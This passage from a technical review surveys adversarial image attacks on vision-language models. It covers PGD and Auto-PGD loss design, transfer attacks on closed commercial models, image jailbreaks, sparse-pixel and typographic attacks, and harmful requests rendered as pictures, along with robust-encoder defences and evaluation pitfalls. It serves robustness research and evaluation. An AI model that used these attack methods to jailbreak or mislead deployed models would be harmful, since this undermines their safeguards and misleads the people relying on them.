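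Raising L makes one wording unlikely, but the model may still answer correctly with another. Suppose the correct answer is "sofa" and the model gives it a probability of 0.90, with 0.08 for "couch". An attack that changes these to 0.01 and 0.95 raises the loss from 0.1 to 4.6, but the model's new answer, "couch", is also correct. Captions can be worded in even more ways. If the reference is "A dog runs along a beach", cutting the probability of the opening "A" to one in a million adds 13.8 to the loss, but the model may just begin with "The" instead.

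The loss also depends on the question. An image that makes the model answer "cat" to "What is the main object?" may not make it answer "no" to "Is there a dog?".

Schlarmann and Hein ran early experiments of this kind in 2023 on OpenFlamingo, an open model that captions images and answers questions about them. According to a summary in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025), perturbations as small as 1/255 gave the attacker full control over the captions.

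Malik and colleagues follow the same method for targeted attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They run Auto-PGD for 10,000 iterations, 100 times as many as one run in AutoAttack, and each iteration has to go through a language model with seven billion parameters. This explains why they use only 25 photographs, with three target captions for each. With the original CLIP encoder, success rates approach 100% at both 4/255 and 8/255.

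### Losses on the image features

An attack can also ignore the text and change the feature vectors that the model computes from the image. An untargeted attack moves them away from those of the original image, while a targeted attack moves them towards those of a different image. Neither needs a reference answer, and an attack that uses only the vision encoder also needs no question and doesn't have to run the language model.

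*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) compares seven untargeted attacks on three models. The researchers asked the models "What is shown in the image?" about 100 ImageNet photographs and ran every attack for 1,000 steps of Adam. The table shows four of the attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.005, or about 1.3 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. Similarity is measured by ROUGE-L, which compares the word sequence of the new reply with that of the original, so a lower score means a stronger attack. Compute is given in trillions of arithmetic operations, presumably per step.

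| Attack | LLaVA-1.5: cost | LLaVA-1.5: similarity | Qwen2.5-VL: cost | Qwen2.5-VL: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA: disrupt intermediate features | 1.1 | 0.558 | 6.1 | 0.434 |
| BSA: disrupt features in every block of the encoder and language model | 10.2 | 0.291 | 29.4 | 0.199 |
| Cross-entropy on the answer | 26.9 | 0.329 | 26.9 | 0.217 |
| SSGRA, the paper's own attack | 26.1 | 0.236 | 13.1 | 0.010 |

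(The paper calls the first model LLaVA-1.5 but cites the report on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, which is a different model.)

SSGRA pushes features towards directions that the model's layers almost cancel out, so that information about the image weakens as it passes through the network. On Qwen2.5-VL, the model's replies after the attack had almost nothing in common with its original replies. On a third model, Gemma 3, SSGRA's lead over BSA was too small to be meaningful.

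FDA is the weakest attack in the table, but when FDA and cross-entropy each run for 1,000 steps on LLaVA-1.5, cross-entropy uses about 24 times as much computation. The ranking also depends on the perturbation budget. On Qwen2.5-VL, cross-entropy beat BSA at a budget of 0.002 (0.282 against 0.352) but lost to it at 0.005.

ROUGE-L measures how much the wording changed, not how wrong the reply is. Suppose the original reply is "a dog on a beach". The wrong reply "a cat on a beach" scores 0.80, while the correct reply "a puppy lying on the sand" scores 0.36. Because a lower score counts as a more successful attack, the harmless paraphrase ranks above the actual error. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues also report BERTScore, which compares meanings using word embeddings and penalises paraphrase less, but neither score measures whether the reply matches the picture.

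A budget of 0.002 is 0.51 of a pixel level, so rounding the image to 8 bits either removes a change or turns it into a full level, almost twice the budget. The paper's algorithm returns the image without rounding it, so its results at the smaller budgets apply to an attacker who can pass decimal pixel values straight to the model. They may not hold if the image is saved as an ordinary file.

### The same kind of model under a weak and a strong attack

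Two studies attacked versions of LLaVA-1.5 on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, and got very different results. Each used 500 examples and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Study | Model | Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | PGD, at most 30 steps | 87.4% | 79.0% |
| Malik and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Auto-PGD, 100 steps, one reference answer | 75.46% | 26.34% |
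| Malik and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Auto-PGD ensemble, several reference answers | 75.46% | 0% |

The 13B result looks much more like a failed attack than an effect of the larger language model, because both models use a similar CLIP encoder.

The large-budget check supports this reading. Fox and colleagues also tried a budget of 255/255, which is no limit, and LLaVA still scored 51.4%. Some questions are easy to guess without the picture, so a working attack may not reduce the score to exactly zero, but it should reduce it to far below half. An attack with no limit should certainly lower the score more than one limited to 8/255.

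The settings suggest several causes. At a budget of 2/255, the attack took five steps of half a level each, so a pixel could barely reach its limit even if every step moved it in the same direction. At 255/255, the attack took 30 steps of 16 levels each. The model ran in half precision. The loss in the paper's update rule depends on the image and the question but not on an answer, so readers cannot tell which words the attack was making less likely.

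The scoring was also lenient. An answer counted as correct if it matched any human answer, contained one, or was contained in one. By that rule, "no" is correct when the reference is "snow", and so is a rambling reply that happens to mention the right word. This inflates accuracy before the attack as well, but it can hide much of the damage when an attack makes the model ramble.

The experiment by Fox and colleagues does not support their conclusion that Llama 3.2 Vision, a Meta model with a different design, is more robust than LLaVA. They base this conclusion on Llama's accuracy falling by fewer points. But Llama scored only 42.8% on unaltered images, compared with the 75.2% that Meta reports, and Fox and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to implementation problems such as the prompt format. At 8/255, Llama lost 9.8 points, or 23% of its original accuracy, while LLaVA lost 8.4 points,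 or 10%. Llama's accuracy under attack also rose from 33.0% at 8/255 to 37.4% at 128/255, which is another sign that the attack was failing to find adversarial images.

### Why PGD settings from classifier work fall short

Ten or twenty PGD steps are often enough to break an undefended classifier, but Malik and colleagues' results show that even 100 steps of Auto-PGD can fall well short on a model that writes text. Doubling the perturbation budget from 4/255 to 8/255 barely lowered accuracy on VQAv2, from 28.40% to 26.34%. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, accuracy rose slightly, from 6.2% to 6.52%. The ensemble reduced both scores to zero, so the model's nearly flat scores under Auto-PGD were not a lower limit on its accuracy under attack.

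The ensemble first runs Auto-PGD in half precision, using several human answers or captions as references. It sets aside examples whose score has fallen below a threshold, then attacks the rest again in single precision. This reserves the more intensive computation for the difficult cases. The paper does not separately test the extra references, extra runs and higher precision, so it is unclear which mattered most.

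The extra references deal with the "sofa" and "couch" problem, because an image has to survive attacks on each accepted wording. The higher precision plausibly helps too, because half precision stores pixel values between 0.5 and 1 in steps of about an eighth of a level. In a run at 8/255, Auto-PGD can reduce its step size to a sixteenth of a level, and rounding may erase a step that small. Half precision also rounds gradient entries smaller than about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to zero, and an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient then doesn't change those pixels. An evaluator who can't run the whole model in single precision can at least store the image in single precision and multiply the loss by a large constant before computing the gradient.

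The weaker attack made one defence look more effective than it was. Earlier work found that changing the prompt, for example by warning that someone may have tampered with the image, made vision-language models more robust. Malik and colleagues note that this work used only a single Auto-PGD attack. When they repeated the test with the ensemble, the altered prompts made undefended models only marginally more robust.

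### Replacing one object with another

In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) tried to make Qwen3-VL, a recent open model, consistently report an object from another picture, which is harder than causing a wrong answer. They used 469 pairs of photographs, such as one of a dog and one of a cat. An attack on the dog photograph succeeds only if the model names a cat as the main object, says that there is a cat, and says that there is no dog. The model answers each question in a new conversation, and another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judges the replies. Nobody checked the judge against human ratings.

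The experiment compared a feature loss with a text loss. The feature attack, TokRA, makes each visual token match the token at the same position in the cat photograph, so it doesn't use a question. The text attack uses PGD to push the model towards answering "cat" when asked about the main object.

| Budget | Feature attack (TokRA): success | Feature attack (TokRA): says the target is present | Text attack (PGD): success |
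|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.7% | 35.0% | not stated |
| 4/255 | 38.2% | 80.6% | about 24% |
| 8/255 | 64.4% | 98.3% | about 24% |
| 16/255 | 72% | not stated | about 24% |

The text attack did well on the question it was optimised for and when the model was asked whether the target was present. It did much worse when the model had to describe the scene or deny that the original object was there. This is a weakness of the loss, which contains one question and one answer and has no term for removing the original object.

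However, the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The feature attack always runs 500 steps of Adam. The text attack moves each pixel by half a level per step, for up to 500 steps, but stops once the target answer becomes the model's most likely one. Zhang and colleagues added this stopping rule because longer runs made the model's language worse.

Early stopping could also explain why the text attack's success rate stays at 24%. The attack starts from the same image and takes steps of the same size at every budget, so it follows the same path until it reaches the budget's limit. If it stops within eight steps, no pixel has moved by more than four levels, and budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 all give the same image. The attack also checks for success before rounding to 8 bits, so it can stop at an image that no longer succeeds after rounding. The reported success rates are valid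 because they use rounded images, but they are a poor guide to what a text loss could achieve. An evaluator could require the target answer to score higher than the alternatives by a margin after rounding, and include several questions in the loss.

A third attack in the comparison, PA-Attack, had a success rate of zero on photographs at every budget. Zhang and colleagues had adapted it from an untargeted method and kept its step size of 4/255, which is four times the whole budget at 1/255. It also aligns features at only one point in the encoder, which matters because Qwen3-VL passes four sets of visual tokens to its language model. The version of TokRA used for the main results aligned all four sets and succeeded on 38.2% of pairs at 4/255. Success fell to 12.6% when it aligned only the main set and rose to 50.1% when it aligned only the other three.

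The feature attack did not converge within 500 steps on LLaVA-1.5, so the paper gives no result for it. Malik and colleagues' text attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time on LLaVA-1.5-7B with the same perturbation budget, but it took 10,000 steps and only had to produce one caption. Neither type of loss is reliably stronger across models, so a careful evaluation would run both.

Counting only complete replacements also misses much partial damage. At 4/255, in 42.4% of TokRA's attempts, the model confirmed the target but failed another question. The model often merged the two pictures into one plausible scene, such as the target's tabby cat lying on the stone steps from the dog photograph.

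On short videos, TokRA succeeded on 35.9% of 128 pairs at a budget of 1/255. The videos came from a different dataset, so this does not prove that video is easier to attack. The attack alters only the frames the model samples, and these were stored without compression in the test.

### Robust vision encoders

The main defence is to train the image encoder on adversarial images. In 2024, Schlarmann, Hein and colleagues introduced FARE, which fine-tunes CLIP's encoder so that its embedding of an attacked image is almost the same as the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image. Because the embeddings stay close to CLIP's, a developer can use the new encoder in an existing model such as LLaVA without retraining the rest.

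Malik and colleagues argue that staying close to CLIP limits how robust an encoder can become. They tested encoders trained without that restriction, and trained LLaVA to work with each one. For a fair comparison, they also retrained FARE at the image resolution that LLaVA-1.5 uses. The table averages results over two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets, at a budget of 8/255. CIDEr scores a caption by the phrases it shares with human captions, giving more weight to unusual phrases. Scores can exceed 100.

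| Encoder | Captions (CIDEr): no attack | Captions: single attack | Captions: ensemble | Questions (accuracy): no attack | Questions: single attack | Questions: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.34 | 5.06 | 1.09 | 54.55% | 12.48% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.56 | 38.98 | 13.03 | 48.54% | 25.92% | 14.19% |
| ViT-B/16, adversarial training on ImageNet only | 54.33 | 20.32 | 7.26 | 36.60% | 19.08% | 10.12% |
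| AdvXL-H, adversarial training on image-text pairs, then ImageNet | 82.89 | 54.72 | 32.93 | 44.58% | 25.76% | 21.28% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial training on image-text pairs only | 96.10 | 64.10 | 41.57 | 51.86% | 32.53% | 25.92% |

On question answering, FARE and AdvXL-H score almost the same under the single attack, but AdvXL-H scores seven points higher under the ensemble. Using only the weaker attack would have hidden one of the main differences between the models.

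The best encoders were adversarially trained on image-text pairs from across the web, whereas FARE and ViT-B/16 were trained on ImageNet. Malik and colleagues conclude that training on images with text matters more than scale alone. The results fit that conclusion but do not separate the effect of text from that of scale, because the web-trained encoders also had far more data and ViT-B/16 is a smaller network. However, AdvXLCLIP-L has the same architecture as the CLIP encoder in LLaVA, so its size cannot explain its lead over FARE.

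Training the rest of LLaVA on adversarial images, with the encoder's weights fixed, helps only if the encoder is already robust. With AdvXLCLIP-L, this training raised accuracy under the attack ensemble from 25.9% to 30.2% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 51.9% to 49.4%. With the original CLIP encoder, it lowered clean accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under the ensemble was still around zero. Updating the robust encoder as well made LLaVA's captions worse under attack.

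Malik and colleagues also tried adding random noise to each image before an undefended LLaVA processed it. Accuracy under attack rose from almost zero to about the level of the robust models, and stayed high when the attacker averaged the loss over several noisy copies of the image. They say that the gains do not hold against a fully adaptive white-box attacker, and present the noise as a practical defence against attackers who don't know about it. These gains should not count towards a model's white-box robustness.

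### Settings to ask for

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues' comparison is a useful example of how to match effort across attacks. They gave every attack the same optimiser and 1,000 steps, tried five learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01, and settled on 0.001 for all of them. They also reported how much computation each method needed. However, they tuned their own attack further, choosing its layers by testing each one on a small validation set and adjusting the balance between its two terms. A stricter comparison would give each baseline the same number of tuning trials as their own attack, on images that do not appear in the final test.

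A report of a white-box attack on a vision-language model should also give:

- **The clean score.** If it is far below the developer's published figure, as with Llama 3.2 Vision, the setup needs fixing before anyone attacks the model.
- **The text in the loss.** This includes the exact prompt, the reference answers, and whether the attack used one answer or several.
- **The scoring rule and the test questions.** A targeted attack needs questions that did not appear in its loss, including one about whether the original object is still there.
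- **Steps, step size and stopping rule for every method and budget.** Equal limits on steps mean little if one attack stops early. If the methods differ greatly in cost, the report should also compare them at equal computation.
- **Numerical precision.** Examples that survive a half-precision attack should face another in single precision.
- **Image size and rounding.** A perturbation added after the model resizes an image is not the same as one added to the original file. Success should be measured on the 8-bit image that the model will receive.
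- **Results at several budgets, including a very large one.** The full-range test in Fox and colleagues' study was enough to reveal that the attack had failed.

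## Attacking a model whose gradients are unavailable

PGD can only run on a model whose weights are available, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their main commercial models private. When a paper from outside these companies reports a "PGD baseline" against one of those models, its researchers must have run PGD on another model and sent the resulting image to the closed one. This is a transfer attack, and the model used to compute the gradients is called the surrogate.

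An attacker without access to gradients can use a transfer attack, or query the target model and estimate the gradient from its outputs. Jain and colleagues list these as the two options.

### Estimating a gradient from queries

A query-based attack adds a faint random pattern to the image, subtracts the same pattern from a second copy, and submits both to the model. The difference between the two scores shows how steeply the score rises in that direction. The attacker repeats this with many patterns, then averages them, weighting each by its measured slope, and uses the result in place of the gradient.

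Estimating the gradient separately for each value in a 224 by 224 colour image takes two queries per value, or 301,056 queries for one gradient step. Using random patterns takes fewer queries but is much less accurate. With 100 patterns, or 200 queries, the estimate typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.026 with the true gradient. Twenty PGD steps at that accuracy would take 4,000 queries, and each step would be mostly noise.

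Attacking without gradients is harder on chat models because they often return only text. Two images that differ by a faint pattern will usually get the same reply, or replies that differ only because the model samples its words at random. The attacker has to score each reply, for example by its similarity to a target caption, and average the scores over repeated queries.

Some attacks that use evolutionary search still need gradients. Evolutionary search keeps a population of perturbations and recombines the best ones, which can work on a closed model. The attack in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also updates each candidate with gradients, so it needs the model's weights. The transferability the paper reports is across tasks, meaning that one image misleads the same model in captioning, object detection and two other tasks.

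### High success on closed models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known positive result for transfer in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. They wanted to make a commercial model describe one photograph as if it were another. They used three CLIP image encoders as surrogates and moved the features of the altered photograph towards those of the target. At each step they compared a random crop of the altered photograph with the target, so that the target's features had to appear in many parts of the picture.

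The M-Attack paper scored its method by having the commercial model caption both the altered image and the target image, then having a language model rate the similarity of the captions from 0 to 1. The table gives the method's success rates.

| Images | ℓ∞ budget | Similarity needed | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4/255 | 0.3 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 100 | 8/255 | 0.3 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
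| 100 | 16/255 | 0.3 | 95% | 78% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 16/255 | 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| 1,000 | 16/255 | 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 16/255 | 0.7 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |

The paper's title claims a success rate above 90%, which holds for three OpenAI models on 100 images at the lowest threshold and the largest budget. The threshold matters a great deal because the judge's instructions describe a score between 0.3 and 0.5 as the same general theme with a different description, and the captions must share a subject only at 0.5 or above. On Claude 3.5, an older method, AnyAttack, succeeds more often than M-Attack at a threshold of 0.3 (21.1% against 19.4%) but less often at 0.5 (4.6% against 5.5%).

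The Claude figures at a threshold of 0.3 on 100 images may also be slightly too high. Li and colleagues used a different step size for Claude 3.5 because it gave better results. With the step size they used elsewhere, success at 16/255 was 26% instead of 29%. Tuning settings based on the target's replies involves querying the target, even if the optimiser doesn't use those replies.

### Why "PGD" says so little about a transfer attack

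The name of an attack's update rule doesn't specify the choices that most affect its success. When Li and colleagues swapped the optimiser in M-Attack, the success rate on GPT-4o was 95% with iterated FGSM, 93% with a momentum version and 95% with a version of PGD that uses Adam. AttackVLM, an earlier attack that compares whole images using a single surrogate, succeeded 2% of the time on the same model with the same budget. A paper could reasonably call either attack PGD, but a new method with a 20% success rate would look ten times as strong as AttackVLM and about a fifth as strong as M-Attack.

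The choice of surrogates has a similar effect, which varies by target. Removing one of the three encoders cut M-Attack's success on Claude 3.5 from 26% to 3%, but reduced it on GPT-4o only from 95% to 91%. Removing a different one cut success on GPT-4o to 66%.

A transfer attack can have a perfect loss curve on the surrogate and still be very weak against the target, so the usual checks on the optimiser don't show whether the attack was strong. Li and colleagues compared several ways of matching the two photographs, and the one that reached the highest similarity between whole images in feature space had the lowest success rate on commercial models. An evaluator can find out why a white-box attack failed by looking at the target's loss, but a failed transfer attack could mean that the target is robust or that the surrogate was poorly chosen.

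### Images that failed to transfer

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it should refuse. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, looked for a single image that would work as a jailbreak for many different requests, and tested it on more than 40 open models.

"Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models" optimised each image for 50,000 steps to make the models produce harmful answers to a set of training requests, then tested it on new requests, with Claude 3 Opus rating how harmful and useful the answers were. Every image worked on the model it was made for, usually within 500 steps. None worked on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model. An image optimised against eight models at once worked on all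 eight but not on any other model.

Attacks transferred only between nearly identical models. Among four models that started from identical weights and trained on overlapping data, an image made for one raised the harmfulness score on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score on the attacked model was about 87.5%. Extra training weakened the effect. An image made for a model after one pass through its training data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with about 30% for an ordinary image. Attacking eight models closely related to the target together worked, except when the target had gone through a different sequence of training stages.

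Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that image jailbreaks transfer poorly because an image gives the optimiser too much freedom, though they do not claim that transferable jailbreaks are impossible. A 512 by 512 colour image has about 10 to the power of 1.9 million possible versions, compared with roughly 10 to the power of 100 for a 20-token text attack. The optimiser can easily find an image that exploits quirks of eight models but nothing they share with a ninth.

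Schaeffer and colleagues also examined a contrary result from Niu and colleagues, who had reported jailbreak images that transferred to several open models. Niu and colleagues counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even nonsense, and gave no success rates for ordinary images. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent LLaVA one of the study's example requests without an image, they got nearly the same harmful reply. The study's reported success rate for LLaVA, about 25%, was also close to the rate Schaeffer and colleagues measured without an attack.

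### A proposed explanation

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer et al., 2025) proposes that attacks on one model's input can transfer to another model, but that attacks on its internal representations transfer only if the two models arrange those representations similarly.

The proof uses two networks that give identical outputs for every input, but the second stores the first's features in rotated form. Any change to the input affects both networks equally. A change to the first network's features, however, points in an arbitrary direction when added to the second's. With 4,096 features and a random rotation, the average size of its effect on the second network is about 1.2% of that on the first, and the change helps the second network as often as it harms it.

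Experiments on classifiers and language models fit this account. Gupta and colleagues optimised text suffixes on two vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others. Some suffixes worked on a new model every time and others never did, so text suffixes can transfer between models in the family that Schaeffer and colleagues had attacked with images.

Applying the theory to images takes an extra step, because pixels are an input and, by the paper's definition, a pixel attack should transfer. Gupta and colleagues argue that, for the language model, text is the real input and an image acts more like a change to its internal activations. This analogy is reasonable for models like LLaVA, but the proof does not cover it. The proof also assumes that both networks compute the same function, and two separately trained models may respond quite differently to a heavily optimised image.

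### How much of the gap the designs explain

M-Attack and the jailbreaks that Schaeffer and colleagues tried differ most in their goals, since M-Attack needs to change only a description. A model that describes photographs well has to recognise the objects in them, so features that represent "cat" in three CLIP encoders have a good chance of representing something similar in another encoder. A jailbreak also has to overcome the language model's training to refuse, and an image encoder contains no information about that training. M-Attack also makes a new image for each pair of photographs, while Schaeffer and colleagues wanted one image to work for every request.

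The surrogates and losses differ too. Li and colleagues matched image features, while Schaeffer and colleagues raised the probability that complete vision-language models would output particular words.

The perturbation budget explains much of the variation within Li and colleagues' results, where success on GPT-4o rose from 26% to 95% as the budget grew from 4/255 to 16/255. It cannot explain the failures, because Schaeffer and colleagues allowed images to start as pure noise and described no limit on how much an image could change, which should have made their attack easier.

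*Seeing No Evil* (2026) tested jailbreak images on closed models. Images optimised on one open model, Qwen-VL, at a budget of 32/255 had average success rates of 17.0% on GPT-4o, 29.6% on Claude 3.5 and 34.8% on Gemini 1.5. An older attack averaged between 5.9% and 11.6%. The newer attack's rates are still far below 95%, despite a budget twice as large as M-Attack's. It succeeded less often on GPT-4o than on Claude 3.5, whereas M-Attack did much better on GPT-4o, so neither model is more robust to both attacks. The rates also vary widely between sets of harmful requests, from 11.4% to 58.7% on Gemini. The results table doesn't include success rates for the same requests with an unaltered image, so some of these successes might have happened without the attack.

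*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that jailbreak images can transfer. It attributes earlier failures to the cross-entropy loss, whose uneven surface makes images overfit the surrogate. Its method restricts the search and smooths the loss. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' suspicion that the optimiser had too much freedom. The negative result of 2024 is therefore best read as a finding about one way of optimising images.

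### The caption attack on newer models

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the caption test on recent commercial models, using 1,000 pairs of photographs and requiring a similarity of at least 0.5. All the attacks in the table had a budget of 16/255 and used the same five surrogates. IAU-FOA is the paper's own method. The last column covers five models tested in August 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6.

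| Attack | Mean success, six models | Lowest and highest | Mean success, five newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 0.1% | 0% to 0.2% | not tested |
| AnyAttack | 0.6% | 0.4% to 0.9% | not tested |
| M-Attack | 34.8% | 21.9% to 53.5% | not tested |
| M-Attack-v2 | 53.7% | 38.3% to 72.3% | 41.7% |
| MPCAttack | 58.9% | 39.0% to 72.4% | 45.2% |
| IAU-FOA | 75.0% | 67.2% to 82.2% | 66.7% |

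The near-zero rows are a control showing that captions of unrelated photographs almost never pass the test by chance. The high rates in the lower rows are therefore real effects of the attacks, and newer commercial models remain vulnerable to them.

The order of the model families has changed since 2025. M-Attack now does better on both Claude models (42.5% and 53.5%) than on either GPT model (21.9% and 28.5%). The change in surrogates may partly explain this, since Li and colleagues used only three.

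Jia and colleagues chose several settings for IAU-FOA by testing it on 100 pairs against the same six commercial models, which could inflate its lead. The newer models offer a cleaner comparison, and its lead over MPCAttack was larger on them, at 21.5 points compared with 16.1. Small samples are a bigger concern, because the three strongest attacks each scored about ten points higher on 100 pairs than on the full 1,000.

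### Precomputed adversarial images

Li and colleagues published their finished adversarial images, so anyone can download them and test a new model on them. This is quick and repeatable, and it needs neither gradients nor a powerful computer. However, it is a particularly limited transfer attack, because the images cannot change in response to the new model.

Suppose a new model correctly describes 950 of the 1,000 original images in a set, but gets 120 of those 950 wrong in their adversarial versions. Its robust accuracy at that budget is then at most 83%. For the other 830 images, we know only that perturbations made for other models didn't work. A white-box attack on the same model might still succeed on all of them, as the strongest attack on LLaVA-1.5 did.

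A better score on a newer model is also hard to interpret. The model may be more robust, or its image encoder may be less similar to the surrogates. Its developer may have trained it on the published files. If the set's creators kept only images that had fooled an older model, that selection lowers the older model's score.

Image processing can also weaken a stored perturbation before the image reaches the model. In Jia and colleagues' tests on 100 pairs, JPEG compression cut M-Attack-v2's average success from 63.8% to 55.7%, and a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood cut it to 34.3%. A new model that resizes or recompresses uploads may therefore appear robust when tested on old files, even though an attacker who allowed for that processing could succeed more often.

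Three control runs make the result easier to interpret. The original images give the model's ordinary error rate. Copies with random noise of the same size show how many errors come from noise alone. Running the adversarial files on a surrogate, or on an older model that they are known to fool, checks that they still work after downloading and conversion. If they no longer fool that model, the test can't show whether the new model resists the attack.

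## Comparing pixel noise with other changes to the image

An attacker can make a model mislabel a photograph of a clock by adding faint noise to every pixel, recolouring a few pixels, pasting on a bright patch, or placing a note that reads "taxi" beside the clock. They can also search for another, unaltered picture of a clock that the model gets wrong. Papers report success rates for all five methods. A fair ranking would compare changes of the same size, but these attacks have no common measure of size.

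### No common budget

The table shows the size of each change on a 224 by 224 colour image, assuming that the few pixels, the patch and the lettering all change from white to black.

| Change | Pixels changed (ℓ0) | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 8/255 on every value | 50,176 | 12.2 | 0.031 |
| 16 pixels | 16 | 6.9 | 1 |
| Patch covering 5% of the image | 2,509 | 86.8 | 1 |
| Lettering whose strokes cover 1% of the image | 502 | 38.8 | 1 |
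| A different photograph | no original | no original | no original |

Giving every attack the same distance budget makes the comparison uneven, whichever distance we use. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the lettering would be only 8 levels darker than the paper, which is barely visible. An ℓ∞ budget of 1 allows the lettering but also allows the noise attack to replace the whole picture. An ℓ2 budget of 12.2 limits the lettering to less than a third of full contrast, while changing 16 pixels requires only about half that budget.

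Papers measure each attack in its own unit, such as pixel levels, a count of pixels, a share of the image area or a font size. Some of these units also cover a different share of the image depending on its resolution. One pixel is about 0.1% of a 32 by 32 image but 0.002% of a 224 by 224 one.

### Sixteen pixels

Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024) report in *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* that a patch of 4 by 4 pixels, or 0.019% of the image, made ALIGN, a CLIP-like model, mislabel 99% of photographs.

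The test used 100 ImageNet photographs that ALIGN had labelled correctly, and any wrong label counted as a success. The attacker could use any colours and make up to 30,000 queries per photograph. An evolutionary search ran for 100 rounds with 300 candidate patches, using only the model's output probabilities.

Botocan and colleagues also tried random patches, using the same number of queries as the evolutionary search, and succeeded on 85% of photographs. Only one of the 30,000 patches tried on a photograph has to work, so if every photograph were equally hard, a success rate of one patch in 16,000 would be enough to produce this result. The evolutionary search succeeded on 14 percentage points more of the photographs than random guessing did.

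The 99% figure is also the highest in the study. When the attacker had to make the model output a chosen label, the patch succeeded on 74% of photographs with ALIGN and about 50% with CLIP. The best attack reached a 45% success rate on ResNet-50, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, and 25% on another.

The arrangement of the pixels mattered too. On CLIP, 16 scattered pixels produced the chosen label 68% of the time, much more often than the patch did. Botocan and colleagues suggest this is because CLIP's encoder divides the image into squares and processes each as a token. The version they tested uses 49 squares, so scattered pixels can alter up to 16 squares, while a 4 by 4 patch can alter at most four. ALIGN's encoder instead slides small filters across the image, which they think makes it more sensitive to a solid block. But scattered pixels worked best on ResNet-50, which also uses sliding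 filters, so the type of encoder cannot be the whole explanation.

So even these two attacks can pose different threats when they change the same number of pixels. When either is compared with PGD, search effort also differs, since 30,000 queries without gradients don't correspond to any particular number of gradient steps.

### Readable words

*SCAM* (2025) introduced a set of 1,162 photographs for testing typographic attacks. Each shows an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The set covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words or short phrases. In a control version, a patch of the note's colour hides the word. The note still covers the same part of the scene, so any difference in accuracy between the two versions comes from the writing.

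The model has to choose between two labels, the object's name and the handwritten word. Across 99 CLIP-type models, the handwriting lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The table shows results for one of these models and for four that generate text.

| Model | Accuracy, word hidden | Accuracy, word visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP encoder used in LLaVA | 99.22% | 33.85% |
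| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | 97.50% | 58.43% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34B | 98.97% | 84.85% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.40% | 84.68% |
| GPT-4o | 99.48% | 96.82% |

The CLIP encoder matches the image to the written word rather than the object about two thirds of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. LLaVA identifies the object more often with the same encoder, especially with the largest language model. The image features must therefore still contain information about the object, even though CLIP's similarity score is usually higher for the word.

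These figures are not comparable with the success rate of a pixel attack on 1,000 ImageNet labels, because a model with two options can make only one kind of mistake. The words are also fixed, whereas PGD searches for the worst change to each image. An attacker who could try several words would presumably do better.

Two words of the same size can differ greatly in how well they mislead a classifier. In *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) added 579 words to 30,940 ImageNet photographs, one word at a time and always in the same yellow font. An open version of CLIP gave the added word as its label on fewer than 5% of photographs for some words and on more than 20% for others. The attack also succeeded more often when the word and the picture were more similar in CLIP's embedding space. Area matters too, as *SCAM* found that accuracy fell as the note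 took up more of the picture.

Many studies add words digitally because photographing real notes is slow. The results in *SCAM* only partly support its claim that this is a reliable substitute. The accuracy of CLIP-type models fell by an average of 36 points when the words were in a computer font, compared with 26 points when the same words were handwritten. On the more accurate of these models, the computer font succeeded on an average of 154 photographs where handwriting failed, and the reverse happened on only 18. The difference between the computer font and handwriting was much smaller for models that write text.

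### The same words as text and as a picture

In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) tested whether four models would comply with 1,000 harmful requests. They sent the requests both as typed text and as pictures of black text on a white background. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o judged that the model had complied.

| Model | Typed text | Picture, best font size | Picture, smallest font size |
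|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% | 1.2% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 75.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% | 23.9% |

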